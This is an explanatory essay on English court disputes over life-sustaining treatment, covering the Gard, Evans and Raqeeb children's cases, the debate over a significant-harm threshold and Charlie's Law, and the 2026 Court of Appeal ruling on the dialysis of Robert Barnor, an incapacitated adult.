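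Both sides had trouble making their evidence consistent. The hospital described a brain so damaged that Charlie could not respond to anything, yet believed he was probably suffering. His parents said that he enjoyed their company and disliked suction and heel pricks. But if he could enjoy their company, he could also suffer during months of intensive care, so their best evidence of pleasure in his life was also evidence that treatment hurt him.

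### The ruling of April 2017

On 11 April Francis ruled that the therapy was not in Charlie's best interests and that doctors could therefore stop the ventilator and provide only palliative care.

The second conclusion follows from the first because the parents had conceded that Charlie's life was not worth sustaining as it was. "We would not fight for the quality of life he has now," his father told the court. The parents wanted to try the therapy for three months and would let him die if he did not improve. Once Francis had rejected the therapy, there was little left to argue about. His ruling is therefore a weak precedent against parents who think that life on a ventilator is worth having even without improvement.

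### Three appeals and a second hearing

The Court of Appeal dismissed the parents' appeal on 23 May. In 2014 a judge had let the parents of Ashya King, a boy with cancer, choose proton therapy abroad, and Charlie's parents argued that they should have the same freedom. In the judgment, which the European Court of Human Rights' *Gard and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2017) quotes at length, Lord Justice McFarlane replied that Ashya's two forms of radiotherapy had equivalent benefits and drawbacks, whereas Charlie's alternative offered him no benefit.

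The parents also argued that a hospital had no power to block a therapy it would not itself provide. McFarlane answered that the parents had raised the therapy, and that the judge had then assessed it himself. The court also rejected their proposal that judges should overrule parents only to prevent significant harm.

The Supreme Court refused a further appeal on 8 June, and the European Court of Human Rights declared the case inadmissible on 27 June. According to the New Law Journal's *Gard and others v United Kingdom* (2017), the European court accepted that the decision interfered with the parents' right to respect for family life, but found the interference lawful and necessary. It checked that English law had a framework for such decisions, that the English court had considered the views of the family and doctors, and that the family could go to court if in doubt. These tests are mostly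 procedural, so the ruling permits the English approach but doesn't show that other European countries must adopt it.

Within days, the parents' lawyers told Great Ormond Street that they had new evidence. Based on new laboratory findings, Hirano now thought the therapy was markedly more likely to help. Bambino Gesù, the Vatican's children's hospital in Rome, had also offered to take Charlie. Great Ormond Street returned to court, and Mr Justice Francis said he would change his decision only for compelling new evidence. He invited Hirano to London to see Charlie for the first time.

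Specialists from several hospitals met on 17 July and asked for scans of Charlie's whole body. The scans showed that he had no muscle left in some places and that fat had replaced much of it elsewhere. This was decisive, because stronger muscles were the main benefit Hirano had expected. The parents accepted that the therapy could no longer help and ended their opposition. On 24 July Francis confirmed his declarations, and Charlie died four days later.

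The scans showed that treatment was pointless in July, but not whether it would have been pointless in January, when Charlie had lost less muscle and Great Ormond Street itself had planned to try it. The best evidence on that question is still the expert testimony from April, which was heavily against the parents but mostly concerned Charlie's brain.

### Alfie Evans, a child without a diagnosis

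Alfie was born in Liverpool on 9 May 2016. At six months he had developed only as far as a baby of two months or younger. He entered Alder Hey Children's Hospital in December 2016 with a chest infection and seizures, and soon needed a ventilator. In January he caught severe pneumonia, and doctors warned his parents that he might not recover. He did recover, and his father, Tom Evans, took this as a sign that the doctors had given up too soon and that Alfie might get better in other ways.

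The main judgment in Alfie Evans's case, by Mr Justice Hayden in the High Court (2018), describes brain scans taken over 14 months. The first, in November 2016, showed delayed development and some abnormal areas that fitted no particular disease. Later scans showed rapid destruction of his brain. Hayden asked for a new scan before he decided, and the result, dated 2 February 2018, was barely recognisable as a brain. Much of the white matter, which carries signals between parts of the brain, now looked almost identical to water. The thalami, which relay sensation, were effectively invisible. Recordings of Alfie's brain activity had been nearly flat since January 2017, except during seizures.

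Nobody could identify Alfie's disease, though an independent expert thought it was probably a mitochondrial disorder. His father, Tom Evans, hoped that a diagnosis might lead to a treatment. The doctors answered that a diagnosis could no longer make a difference, because the brain cannot regrow lost tissue. Every specialist who assessed Alfie agreed, including those his parents had chosen.

Tom Evans also showed the court videos of Alfie apparently responding to people. In one, Alfie seemed to give a full yawn. Hayden watched it repeatedly and recalled a neurologist to explain it. The neurologist said too little of Alfie's brain remained for a purposeful yawn, so this had to be a reflex. Hayden accepted the explanation because it matched the scans and recordings.

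### What the doctors disagreed about

Doctors from the Bambino Gesù hospital in Rome had examined Alfie and offered a tracheostomy, a feeding tube into his stomach and long-term ventilation, but no treatment for the underlying disease. They warned that the journey might cause continuous seizures and further brain damage. If treatment in Rome did not help, his parents wanted to take him to a hospital in Munich, and then home.

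Nikolaus Haas, a professor of intensive care in Munich and one of the parents' experts, accepted Alder Hey's prognosis but not its plan. He thought Alfie could travel safely and asked how, if the journey was too risky, doctors could propose removing the ventilator, which would kill Alfie. He wanted Alfie to spend the rest of his life with his family, preferably at home. He added that Germans had learned from their history that society should not withdraw life support from severely handicapped children against their parents' will when nobody was sure what the child felt.

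Hayden called that last remark inflammatory. As a "comprehensive answer" to Haas, he cited a letter in which Pope Francis said that doctors may morally stop treatment that is out of proportion to the good it can do. But the letter did not show that Alfie's ventilator was disproportionate, or settle who should decide when a patient cannot. It counters the view that life support must always continue, whereas Haas had argued for continuing it when the parents wanted it and the child's feelings were uncertain.

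Hayden gave a better reason elsewhere in the judgment for not letting Alfie travel. The doctors thought it unlikely that Alfie could feel pain, but none could exclude it, particularly during seizures. Travel would expose him to infection and disrupt the drugs that partly controlled his seizures. Hayden said he might have accepted these risks if Alfie had any prospect of treatment. There was none, so on 20 February 2018 he ruled that Alfie needed palliative care, and his order required it to be given at Alder Hey.

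### Citizenship and the days after the ventilator

Alfie's parents lost in the Court of Appeal in March, in *E (A Child)* (2018). The Supreme Court and the Strasbourg court then turned them down. In April they argued that the hospital was unlawfully detaining Alfie, and that parents had an "unfettered right" to make choices for him. The Court of Appeal rejected these arguments in *Evans & Anor v Alder Hey Children's NHS Foundation Trust & Ors* (2018) as an attempt to reopen the same dispute under another name.

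On 23 April the Italian ambassador told the High Court that Italy had made Alfie a citizen and wanted him returned. Hayden refused, explaining in *Alder Hey Children's NHS Foundation Trust v Evans & Anor* (2018) that jurisdiction over a child normally depends on where the child lives, and Alfie had never been to Italy. Doctors removed the ventilator that night, with his parents present.

Alfie kept breathing, and the next day his father told the court that he was "significantly better" than the judges had thought and asked Hayden to set the ruling aside. Hayden answered that nothing had changed, because Alfie's brain stem could still just keep him breathing. He suggested that Alfie's parents and doctors discuss moving him to a ward, a hospice or home. The Court of Appeal (2018) rejected a further appeal from the parents on 25 April, and Alfie died on 28 April.

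Alfie Evans's survival for a few days without the ventilator contradicted some of the evidence. His neurologist had called him completely dependent on it, and Haas had expected him to die immediately without it. But another specialist, Judith Cross, had correctly said that he might breathe for a short time and that this would not keep him alive for long. His breathing also revealed very little about the parts of his brain that the scans had shown to be missing. Tinslee Lewis's survival was much stronger evidence against her doctors, because she improved enough to go home and they had seen no likelihood of such improvement.

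### Campaigns and threats

Charlie's parents raised £1.3 million for treatment in the United States, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Appeal judges uphold decision to withdraw life-support for Charlie Gard*. By July 2017 the Vatican, Donald Trump and Theresa May, then prime minister, had become involved. Some staff at Great Ormond Street received serious threats and abuse, but Mr Justice Francis said the parents were not responsible for this.

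At Alder Hey, supporters of Alfie's family reportedly blocked roads and entered the intensive care unit, frightening staff and other families. The Court of Appeal called these reports alarming but had not investigated them. It found that a letter from the Christian Legal Centre, a campaigning organisation, had wrongly told Tom Evans that he could lawfully take his son away. He went to the hospital with a foreign doctor and an air ambulance crew, which led to a confrontation involving the police.

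### How the cases compare

| | Charlie Gard | Alfie Evans |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a treatment to try? | An experimental therapy, untested on his mutation | None for the disease, only continued life support |
| Could he suffer? | Probably, in the hospital's view | Unlikely, but doctors could not exclude it |
| What did the parents think of his life as it was? | Not worth sustaining without hope of improvement | Worth continuing |
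| Why did the judge refuse a transfer? | Almost no chance of benefit, with more pain in the meantime | Risks of the journey, with no treatment at the end |
| Did the judge call treatment futile? | Yes, and this largely decided the case | Yes, but he said this was not enough by itself |

Neither judge based his decision on cost, so an offer to pay could not change the result. Great Ormond Street's expert said the hospital would have provided the therapy itself if it had thought the therapy would help, and Francis accepted this. In Alfie's case, Haas estimated that 14 days in Munich would cost about €65,000, but Hayden did not give cost as a reason for keeping him in Liverpool.

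Both judges used the word "futile", though the legal test was the child's best interests. Francis used it in more than one sense. He first said the therapy would have no effect, which is physiological futility. Later he said its chance of any benefit was "as close to zero as makes no difference", which is quantitative futility. He also defined the word as "pointless or of no effective benefit", which leaves room for a judgment about what counts as a benefit.

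The differences mattered because Hirano had told Francis that the therapy might strengthen Charlie's muscles, which would have been an effect. Francis could still reasonably find that stronger muscles were no real benefit to a child whose brain would not recover, but that finding rests on a judgment about Charlie's quality of life as well as on the science. On appeal, the parents' lawyers pointed out that doctors look for a real prospect of cure or relief, while the law can recognise a smaller benefit. McFarlane thought the distinction made no difference here because Francis had found no benefit at all.

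Hayden used the word "futile" more carefully. He accepted that treatment for Alfie was futile, but said this did not automatically justify stopping the ventilator, because life has value in itself. The ventilator was working, and one of the parents' experts thought that good intensive care could keep Alfie alive for a long time. But doctors could not treat the disease or restore any awareness, so treatment was "futile" in the qualitative sense.

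Hayden's other reasons were less clear. He found the atmosphere around Alfie's bed peaceful and even happy, and disagreed with the boy's guardian that his life lacked dignity. But he concluded that more ventilation would compromise Alfie's "future dignity" and fail to respect his autonomy. Autonomy usually means living by one's own choices, and Alfie had never been able to make any. The possible pain and the lack of any treatment are stronger reasons for the ruling.

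### The parents' strongest case

Both families wanted to move their child to another hospital, so they were not asking unwilling doctors to continue treatment indefinitely. Many arguments for letting doctors refuse treatment concern the doctor's conscience or the use of scarce beds, and a transfer would have dealt with both. Charlie's parents asked the Supreme Court how a hospital could stop them from moving their son to another team. In Texas, the other hospital's offer to treat him would have been enough to allow the move.

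The parents could also argue that the boys had little to lose, since each would die without the ventilator. If Charlie felt nothing, three more months of treatment would not hurt him, and even a tiny chance of improvement was better than none. If he could feel something, he might also feel his parents holding him, and they knew better than anyone how he responded. Alfie's parents had a further argument after Hayden wrote that the hospital in Rome offered only another end-of-life plan. If both hospitals were proposing ways for a child to die, it is hard to see why his parents should not choose between them, as Ashya King's parents had chosen between two forms of radiotherapy.

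The judges reasoned mainly that a child has rights of his own. Parents usually protect those rights best, but Lady Hale held that they cannot insist on treatment "by anyone" that is against the child's interests. This applies even if another doctor is willing to give the treatment, because its effect on the child is the same. If Charlie was in pain in London, he would have been in pain in America too, and even the therapy's advocate did not expect it to help his brain. The Supreme Court likewise held in Alfie's case that doctors may not lawfully give treatment that is against a child's interests, even if it causes no significant harm.

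This is a good answer if the child can suffer. Love and money do not entitle a parent to put a child through months of pain for almost no chance of benefit, and this argument does not depend on a doctor's conscience. It also explains why Rome and Liverpool were not equal options, because Rome's plan included surgery, a risky journey and much longer on a ventilator.

The argument that a child might suffer, for example on a flight, is weaker if the child feels nothing, which the doctors thought more likely in Alfie's case. Hayden could still rely on the *James* rule that treatment must do the patient some good, and on guidance from the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health that life support may be wrong even without pain if the child cannot benefit from it. But according to the guidance, families differ over what counts as a benefit. Alfie's parents, who were Roman Catholics, could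 reply that his life was a good whether or not he was aware of it. Hayden agreed that life has intrinsic value, but did not explain how much value it had in Alfie's case or why a small risk of pain outweighed it.

So the decision about Charlie is easier to justify than the decision about Alfie, even though Alfie's brain damage was better documented. Charlie's parents shared the judge's view of what made life worth continuing, and disagreed with him mainly about medical facts on which nearly all the experts disagreed with them. Alfie's parents disagreed with the judge about the value of life itself, which medical evidence could not settle.

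The courts did not have to decide in either case what to do when a foreign hospital offers a treatment with a real chance of success. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Alternative treatment for seriously ill child not in his best interests* (2017) gives the example of a gene therapy available in the United States but not in Britain. The child's best interests might then favour the parents' wishes, as they did in 2019 when a judge let Tafida Raqeeb go to an Italian hospital, though she had no prospect of a cure.

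## Should parents be overruled only to prevent significant harm?

The parents of Charlie Gard and Alfie Evans asked the appeal courts to change the legal test so that a judge could overrule parents only to protect a child from significant harm. They lost, but the idea has supporters among legal scholars and in Parliament, where the House of Lords voted for a version of it in 2022.

### The two rules

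Under the best interests rule, the judge chooses the available option that is best for the child. Under the significant harm threshold, the judge first decides whether the parents' choice would probably cause the child significant harm. If it would not, the parents' choice stands, even if the judge thinks another option is better. If it would, the judge then chooses the best option for the child.

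English courts already use these two stages when a local authority wants to take a child into care. Under the Children Act 1989, a court can make a care order only if it finds that the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm.

A judge applying the best interests test stops treatment when its burden on the child outweighs its benefit, both compared with dying under palliative care. Under a significant harm threshold, the judge may stop treatment only when the burden outweighs the benefit by enough to count as significant harm. Nobody can measure these burdens and benefits, but in principle the two rules give different results when the burden is greater than the benefit but not by enough to meet the threshold.

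Suppose a two-year-old with a fatal muscle disease will live for about three more weeks on a ventilator. She sleeps most of the time, dislikes having her airway suctioned, and only occasionally seems to notice her parents. Her doctors want to stop ventilation. Her parents want her to live until her grandparents arrive from abroad, and another hospital will take her. A judge might find that the discomfort slightly outweighs the comfort she gets from her family. That finding would be enough to stop the ventilator under a best-interests test, but if parents can be overruled only to prevent significant harm, the decision stays with them, because three weeks of slight discomfort probably doesn't qualify.

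### The argument for giving parents more room

The case for a significant-harm threshold starts from what parents may do in everyday life. They can choose a mediocre school or move a child away from her friends for a job. The legal scholars Cressida Auckland and Imogen Goold point out that parents also have to consider their other children and the family's money. If parents always had to do what was best for one child, most would regularly break the rule. Bridgeman (2024) reviews and criticises Auckland and Goold's work in *Rights of the Child or Parental Authority in Children’s Medical Treatment Cases?*.

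An opponent can accept all this and reply that courts leave such decisions alone because little depends on them. Auckland and Goold think parents should have authority over serious medical decisions too, because parents know the child best and care most about what happens. But the philosopher Dave Archard points out that this appeals to parents' special knowledge, which does not give them a moral right to choose. Parents may know better than anyone whether their son likes being held, but they don't know better than a neurologist whether a drug will reach his brain.

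The next premise is that reasonable people disagree about what benefits a child. Auckland and Goold describe Charlie's case as a decision about "which chances are worth taking and at what cost", and say it has no right answer. That description fits Alfie's case better, because the dispute there was about the value of life itself, while Charlie's was mainly about medical facts. Bridgeman replies that by the time a dispute reaches court, the child's doctors usually regard the treatment as unethical and have second opinions supporting them. In Bridgeman's view, parents should not be able to make a doctor give such treatment. This is a good reason not to compel the first hospital to treat the child, but it doesn't apply to a second hospital whose doctors are willing to.

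The last premise is that the state needs a special reason to interfere in a family. Goold objects that an English court can decide any question about a child's welfare once somebody applies, which she calls "an exceptionally large intrusion". Bridgeman answers that nobody takes the small decisions to court. The premise is strongest when a judge forbids a transfer, because the state is then stopping parents from doing something they could otherwise do. When a judge only allows doctors to stop treatment in their own hospital, it's less clear that the state is interfering with the parents rather than declining to help them.

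Together, these premises support letting parents make some choices that are less than best. They do not show how large *m* should be when a child may be in pain.

### The harm principle and the zone of parental discretion

The best-known version of the threshold in medical ethics is the harm principle, which the American paediatrician Douglas Diekema proposed in 2004. He was writing about parents who refuse treatment that doctors recommend, such as a blood transfusion. In his view, the state may intervene only if the refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm and several other conditions are met. The harm must be imminent, and the treatment must be necessary and known to work. The treatment must also offer a much better balance of benefit and burden than the parents' option. There must be no way of preventing the harm that is less intrusive for the parents, and most parents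 should be able to agree that intervening is reasonable.

In a futility dispute, the parents want treatment, and any harm comes from that treatment. Diekema's conditions still help, especially the one about less intrusive alternatives. If doctors want to stop a ventilator because a child is in pain, they should first have to show that better pain relief would not control it. But if controlling the pain means keeping the child unconscious, the child also loses whatever pleasure the parents hoped to preserve.

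Lynn Gillam, an Australian clinical ethicist, uses the term "zone of parental discretion" for choices that are not the best for a child but are not harmful either. Suppose parents want to postpone a child's operation until the school holidays, which will mean a few more weeks of mild symptoms. The doctors may think this is a poor choice, but it falls within the zone, so they should try to persuade the parents and accept their decision if they can't.

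Gillam designed the zone of parental discretion to help clinicians decide when to challenge parents, so a hospital can use it whatever test the courts apply. In England, for example, doctors could ask whether a proposed transfer would harm the child before deciding whether to contest it.

### Whose interests are they?

Critics of the threshold object that parents have no right to give up a child's interests, because those interests do not belong to them. When the Lords debated one reform bill, Baroness Brinton cited the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and argued that the views of loving parents should not come before the child's interests. In the example of the two-year-old, the grandparents' visit matters mainly to the adults, but she endures three weeks of discomfort for it.

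Supporters can reply that family life often involves small sacrifices of this kind, and that a child also has an interest in belonging to a family that makes its own decisions. As in the Gard and Evans cases, the objection is most convincing if the child can suffer.

Bridgeman also warns that a threshold would return the law to its position before the 1980s. Her example is John Pearson, a baby with Down's syndrome whose parents rejected him. Their doctor, Leonard Arthur, prescribed only nursing care and a sedative, and the baby died. In 1981 a jury acquitted Arthur of attempted murder. The case is a strong argument against unlimited parental authority but a weak one against a harm threshold, because allowing the death of a baby who could have lived is clearly a significant harm.

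Another objection is that "harm" is as open to dispute as "interests". Whether treatment harms a child depends on what it is compared with. The relevant comparison is with death, because the parents cannot choose a healthy childhood, however terrible life on a ventilator is beside one. Treatment is then harmful only if being alive is worse for the child than dying, and a judge applying best interests has to decide much the same thing. Judges using the harm threshold therefore still have to make a decision about the value of a child's life, but the parents win if the judge is unsure or thinks the difference is small.

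### Would the parents have lost anyway?

The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court both thought that Charlie's case would have met the threshold, because he was likely to come to significant harm if his suffering continued with no realistic prospect of improvement. This was reasonable given the trial judge's finding that Charlie probably felt pain, but the conclusion depends on that finding.

If a child certainly feels nothing, treatment cannot hurt her, so a court could find significant harm only by counting something she does not experience. It might say that years of invasive treatment offend her dignity, though people disagree about what dignity requires. Or it might say that treatment without benefit is itself a harm. But it would then overrule parents whenever it saw no benefit, and the significant harm threshold would hardly differ from the rule it was meant to replace.

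Real cases are harder because doctors can rarely be certain that a child feels nothing. In English care cases, courts treat harm as "likely" if there is a real possibility of it that they cannot sensibly ignore, given how serious the harm would be. By that standard, the chance that Alfie felt pain during his seizures might have been enough. If the threshold required pain to be more likely than not, his parents would probably have won, since his doctors thought it unlikely that he could feel any. The claim that the threshold makes no difference is therefore right for Charlie but doubtful for Alfie. It is wrong for the child who feels nothing, unless harm includes things she cannot feel.

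### Tafida Raqeeb

Tafida Raqeeb was four when a malformed blood vessel burst in her brain in February 2019, leaving her dependent on a ventilator. The Royal London Hospital wanted to stop treatment. Her parents found a children's hospital in Genoa, the Gaslini, that would take her. It proposed a tracheostomy and a feeding tube, which would not cure her but might eventually allow her to live at home.

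In *Raqeeb v Barts NHS Foundation Trust*, the judge, MacDonald (2019), found that Tafida Raqeeb probably had minimal awareness and probably felt no pain in her usual state. She was medically stable, and doctors expected her to live another ten to twenty years if ventilation continued. They also expected her to develop further problems, including epilepsy, a curved spine and dislocated hips.

The British doctors who gave an opinion on Tafida's medical interests thought her life support should stop. MacDonald accepted that treatment was futile in the technical sense that it would restore very little function. But he thought she could still benefit from being at home with her family, and from staying alive in keeping with the Muslim faith in which they were raising her, even if she was barely aware of either.

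MacDonald adapted this argument from an earlier case about Anthony Bland, a man in a vegetative state. One of the judges had said that people have interests in things they never consciously experience, so being kept alive could be bad for Bland although he felt nothing. MacDonald reasoned that an unaware patient could also benefit from something without feeling it. The logic is fair, but it makes such cases harder to predict, because a brain scan cannot show whether a child has a benefit that does not have to be felt.

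The parents' best evidence was about how hospitals treated other children. An intensive care consultant told the court that a unit the size of his own in Manchester admitted a child in a broadly similar condition at least once every three or four months. Most recovered to their previous state and left without anyone raising the question of stopping treatment. Tafida's doctor agreed that other children with similar brain damage received long-term life support, and said that whether they did could sometimes depend on how the injury arose. It is hard to argue that treatment is against one child's interests when hospitals routinely give it to others like her.

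The hospital argued that nobody could completely rule out that Tafida felt pain. MacDonald replied that the standard of proof was the balance of probabilities, and that he could not treat a possibility as a fact, especially when the result would be her death. The judge in Alfie's case had given possible pain more weight, but the journey would also have been riskier for Alfie. Tafida's doctors agreed that she could travel safely.

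MacDonald also relied on a 1996 judgment in which the Court of Appeal let a mother refuse a liver transplant for her toddler. One of the judges said that the more room there is for reasonable disagreement, the more a court should be inclined to leave the decision to the parents. English law therefore already has something like Gillam's zone, although a judge decides how wide it is in each case. On 3 October 2019 MacDonald ruled, "on a fine balance", that continued treatment was in Tafida's best interests.

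Defenders of the current law can cite the ruling as proof that parents can win under the best interests test. But Tafida's parents won only after five days of hearings, before a judge who wrote that he had "wrestled with" the decision. Under a harm threshold the case would not have been close, because Tafida was probably not in pain and treatment placed little burden on her. Her mother, a solicitor, has since called for a clear law against blocking a transfer when a reputable hospital is willing to treat the child.

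By January 2020 Tafida had left intensive care and could spend an hour off the ventilator, according to BBC News' *Tafida Raqeeb*. One of her Italian doctors still thought giving a prognosis was "practically impossible", according to Newham Recorder's *Tafida Raqeeb out of intensive care*. In March 2022 she was still in hospital in Italy, but her parents said she was breathing without a ventilator, according to Arab News' *Girl, 7, ‘making progress’ in Italy hospital after UK doctors gave up* (2022).

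By the time of the hearing, the doctors expected the child to survive for years on a ventilator, although Arab News presents her as having survived after doctors said she had no hope. Other doctors had told her parents in March 2019 that she was extremely unlikely to live. If her parents' account is right, the British doctors were too pessimistic about her breathing. But that account doesn't show whether she had become more aware of her family, which mattered more to the argument about whether treatment was doing her any good.

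### Charlie's Law

Charlie's parents have campaigned since his death for a change in the law. According to the Charlie Gard Foundation's *Charlie's Law*, the proposal would restrict court involvement to cases with a risk of significant harm. It would also give families access to mediation, ethics committees, medical records, second opinions and legal aid. Parliament could provide legal aid without changing the legal test, and that aid would have spared Alfie's father from questioning medical experts himself.

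Supporters have put several versions before Parliament. The Labour MP Bambos Charalambous introduced one in the Commons in March 2020, according to Charlie Gard Foundation's *Charlie's Law Blog* (2020). In the Lords, Baroness Finlay, a professor of palliative medicine, proposed three different tests:

| Proposal | Test for the court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of October 2019 | No order may stop parents seeking "disease-modifying treatment" that is not harmful, if another reputable hospital will provide it | Did not pass |
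| Bill of January 2020 | The court assumes that the parents' proposal is in the child's best interests unless the contrary is clearly established | Did not pass |
| Amendment to the Health and Care Bill, 2022 | The hospital must show that the proposed treatment would be likely to cause significant harm | Passed in the Lords, but the government did not adopt it |

The 2019 wording would probably not have helped Alfie or Tafida, because nobody was offering to treat the cause of either child's condition. The January 2020 bill kept the best interests test and put the burden of proof on the hospital. Bridgeman doubts this would have changed many results, since independent experts usually support the hospital in court. The change could still have decided a case as close as Tafida's.

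The Lords passed the 2022 amendment by 112 votes to 107, according to the Charlie Gard Foundation's *Latest News*. A PoliticsHome article by a sponsor of Charlie's Law says the test is whether an alternative treatment could cause a "disproportionate risk of significant harm". Much of the old argument would remain under this test, because a judge would have to weigh the risk against the possible benefit to decide whether it was disproportionate.

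Charlie's parents believe that the law they proposed would have let him travel, because there was too little evidence that moving him risked harm. But the judges were mainly concerned about him spending more months on a ventilator, so a court would probably have reached the same decision unless the law required it to consider only the journey.

### The 2023 review and the evidence on mediation

The government agreed to commission an independent review instead of adopting the amendment. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Disagreements in the care of critically ill children* (2023) made 16 recommendations. They included giving families proper notice of court action and setting up a government taskforce to carry out the changes, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Taskforce ‘needed in nightmare disputes’ over care of critically ill children*. Christian Today's *Review into care of critically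 ill children a 'missed opportunity'* reports that others called for better information for parents, for instance on how to get a second opinion. Christian campaigners who wanted more openness about these decisions were disappointed.

In January 2024 a minister told the Lords that NHS England had appointed regional "conflict champions" and introduced online training in managing conflict, and that the Ministry of Justice planned a round table on less adversarial courts (Parallel Parliament, 2024). These measures might prevent some disputes, but they give parents no new rights once a dispute reaches a judge.

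Mediation has support from people who disagree about the legal test. The judge in Charlie's case recommended trying it in every such dispute, even if it only helped each side understand the other. Benbow (2020), in *Tafida Raqeeb v. Barts NHS Foundation Trust and Others [2019]*, argues that Tafida's case strengthens the argument for mediation. The Charlie Gard Foundation calls mediation cheaper, faster and more effective than going to court, but gives no figures.

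There is too little evidence to say how often mediation works. The Nuffield review called for more research and made no firm proposal for building mediation into the process, according to the University of Reading's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics report shows need for more mediation research*. A success rate alone would not show whether mediation resolved the disputes, because families who agree to it may already be more willing to compromise. A useful study would compare similar disputes in hospitals that do and don't offer early mediation, and record whether parents felt they had a real choice.

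Mediation seems most promising when the two sides can agree to wait. Tafida's Italian doctors suggested continuing intensive care until her prognosis was clearer, which they thought might take up to a year after the injury, and then making a new care plan. A mediator could have proposed this to both sides without asking either to give up its view of her life. A compromise would have been harder to find for Alfie, whose parents thought his life worth continuing even without improvement.

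As of 2026, English judges still decide children's cases by the child's best interests, and Parliament has not enacted any version of Charlie's Law. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a family's dispute with St Helier Hospital over life support (Lykins, 2026, *U.K. Supreme Court to weigh life-support patients' rights*), but the patient is an adult, so the case does not depend on how much authority parents should have.

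## May doctors stop treating an incapacitated adult without going to court?

In the St Helier dispute, doctors stopped Robert Barnor's dialysis in February 2026 without asking a judge. His hospital trust called this a clinical decision and said no court needed to consider whether it was in his best interests. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026). Under the current law of England and Wales, doctors may stop life-sustaining treatment without going to court if everyone concerned agrees. If the family still objects after discussion, the NHS must take the dispute to court.

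### Two rules that usually fit together

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone who decides for an adult who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests. The decision-maker must consider the patient's wishes, beliefs and values, and consult the people who care about the patient. Relatives have no automatic power to decide. If they and the doctors disagree, the Court of Protection, a specialist court for adults who lack capacity, can decide.

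The other rule protects doctors from having to provide every treatment a patient wants. Leslie Burke, who had a degenerative brain disease, feared that doctors would one day stop his tube feeding against his wishes. In his 2005 case, the Court of Appeal accepted that doctors decide which treatments are "clinically indicated" and offer those, and the patient then chooses among them. If the patient wants a different treatment, the doctor does not have to provide it but should offer to arrange a second opinion.

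Lady Hale applied the same limit to courts in *Aintree v James*. A court that chooses for a patient has only the options the patient would have had. She applied the limit again in *N v ACCG* (2017), where a disabled man's parents wanted care that a public body refused to fund.

The rules don't conflict if doctors offer two treatments and the court picks one. But when doctors offer only comfort care, the court may have nothing to choose between, or the refusal to offer anything else may itself be a decision that has to serve the patient's best interests.

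Two judges gave opposite answers in 2024. Mr Justice Hayden agreed with doctors who had decided against artificial nutrition for a woman in her late eighties, but held that a court must resolve such conflicts. In *Re AA*, doctors planned to stop tube feeding a 33-year-old man over his parents' objection. Mrs Justice Henke held that there was no best interests decision to make because only one option was available, and she refused to "rubber stamp" the doctors' plan.

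### Robert Barnor's dialysis

Barnor, a married father of five, collapsed with a stroke in April 2025 and later had more strokes. Over many months, his doctors found no reliable sign of awareness, and they thought he would never regain consciousness. His family thought he was improving. His daughter, Lesley Townsend, said he followed people with his eyes, blinked on request, and squeezed his wife's hand harder when asked. She filmed some of his movements until, by her account, staff told the family to stop.

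He also needed dialysis twice a week. In the autumn the trust consulted three outside specialists. An intensive care doctor and a kidney doctor examined him, and neither thought he should have long-term dialysis. The third, Lynne Turner-Stokes, is the national clinical lead for prolonged disorders of consciousness, which are lasting vegetative or minimally conscious states after brain injury. She spoke to the doctors but did not examine him. She agreed that he was dying and that further treatment was futile, but much of her report advised the trust on how to make and record its decision.

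If the doctors refused dialysis because it was clinically inappropriate, she wrote, the family's usual remedy was to apply for judicial review themselves, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. If the doctors refused because dialysis was not in his best interests, the trust would have to take any dispute to the Court of Protection. A doctor's first message to her had used the words "best interest", so she recommended that the team check what it had written in his notes. She also recommended changing his diagnosis in the notes from a prolonged disorder of consciousness to a "terminal decline in consciousness", to which the national guidelines' rules on detailed assessment do not apply.

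Her advice matched the law as many lawyers then understood it. But on that understanding, a family's access to a judge would depend on how the doctors had described their decision, even if the doctors, the treatment and the reasons for stopping it were the same.

On 30 January 2026 Barnor's dialysis line became blocked. Doctors fitted a temporary one in his groin, and on 6 February they told the family they would not replace the long-term line. He had his last dialysis on 11 February. The same day, the trust's solicitors sent the family the three specialists' reports, the last from November. The solicitors apologised for any confusing language and said the trust would not apply to the court, because there was no best interests decision to make.

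Two days later, Mrs Townsend applied to the Court of Protection, where relatives need permission to start a case. Mrs Justice Theis refused permission on 17 February. She reasoned that the court had no option to consider, because the doctors had decided not to offer dialysis and a patient with capacity could not have forced them to offer it. The Court of Appeal heard her urgent appeal on 23 February and told the parties the next day that Mrs Townsend had won. The Court of Protection was due to hear her case on 27 February, but Barnor died that morning.

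### "No carve out" for clinical decisions

Lord Justice Baker gave the main judgment on 3 March, and the other two judges agreed. He held that every decision about the treatment of an incapacitated adult must serve the patient's best interests, and that "there is no carve out for 'clinical decisions'". If discussion and mediation fail to resolve a dispute over life-sustaining treatment, the NHS body responsible for the patient must apply to the court and pay for the application. The hospital may not stop treatment on clinical grounds before the court decides.

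Baker relied heavily on *NHS Trust v Y*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision. For 25 years before it, doctors had applied to court before withdrawing life-sustaining treatment from such patients, even if everyone agreed. The Supreme Court held that they no longer needed to apply before withdrawing tube feeding, but Lady Black wrote that an application "can and should be made" if someone with an interest in the patient's welfare disagrees. In 2020 Hayden issued guidance that made this a firm duty for all life-sustaining treatment. Baker thought Henke's approach in *Re AA* was inconsistent with these principles.

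Baker overstated the case when he called the principles clearly and consistently established. He quoted the Royal College of Physicians' guidelines in support, but under the same guidelines, refusing clinically inappropriate treatment is also "not a matter to be considered with reference to the Mental Capacity Act". Theis, the Court of Protection's vice-president, had accepted the trust's argument. So had the lawyer for the Official Solicitor, a public official who represents people without capacity.

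### What can a court achieve if it cannot order treatment?

A judge decides whether treatment is in the patient's best interests, but Baker kept the rule that a judge can never compel doctors to provide treatment they consider clinically inappropriate. If a judge had found on 27 February that dialysis was in Barnor's best interests, his doctors could still have refused to fit a new line. Baker did not explain what would happen in that case.

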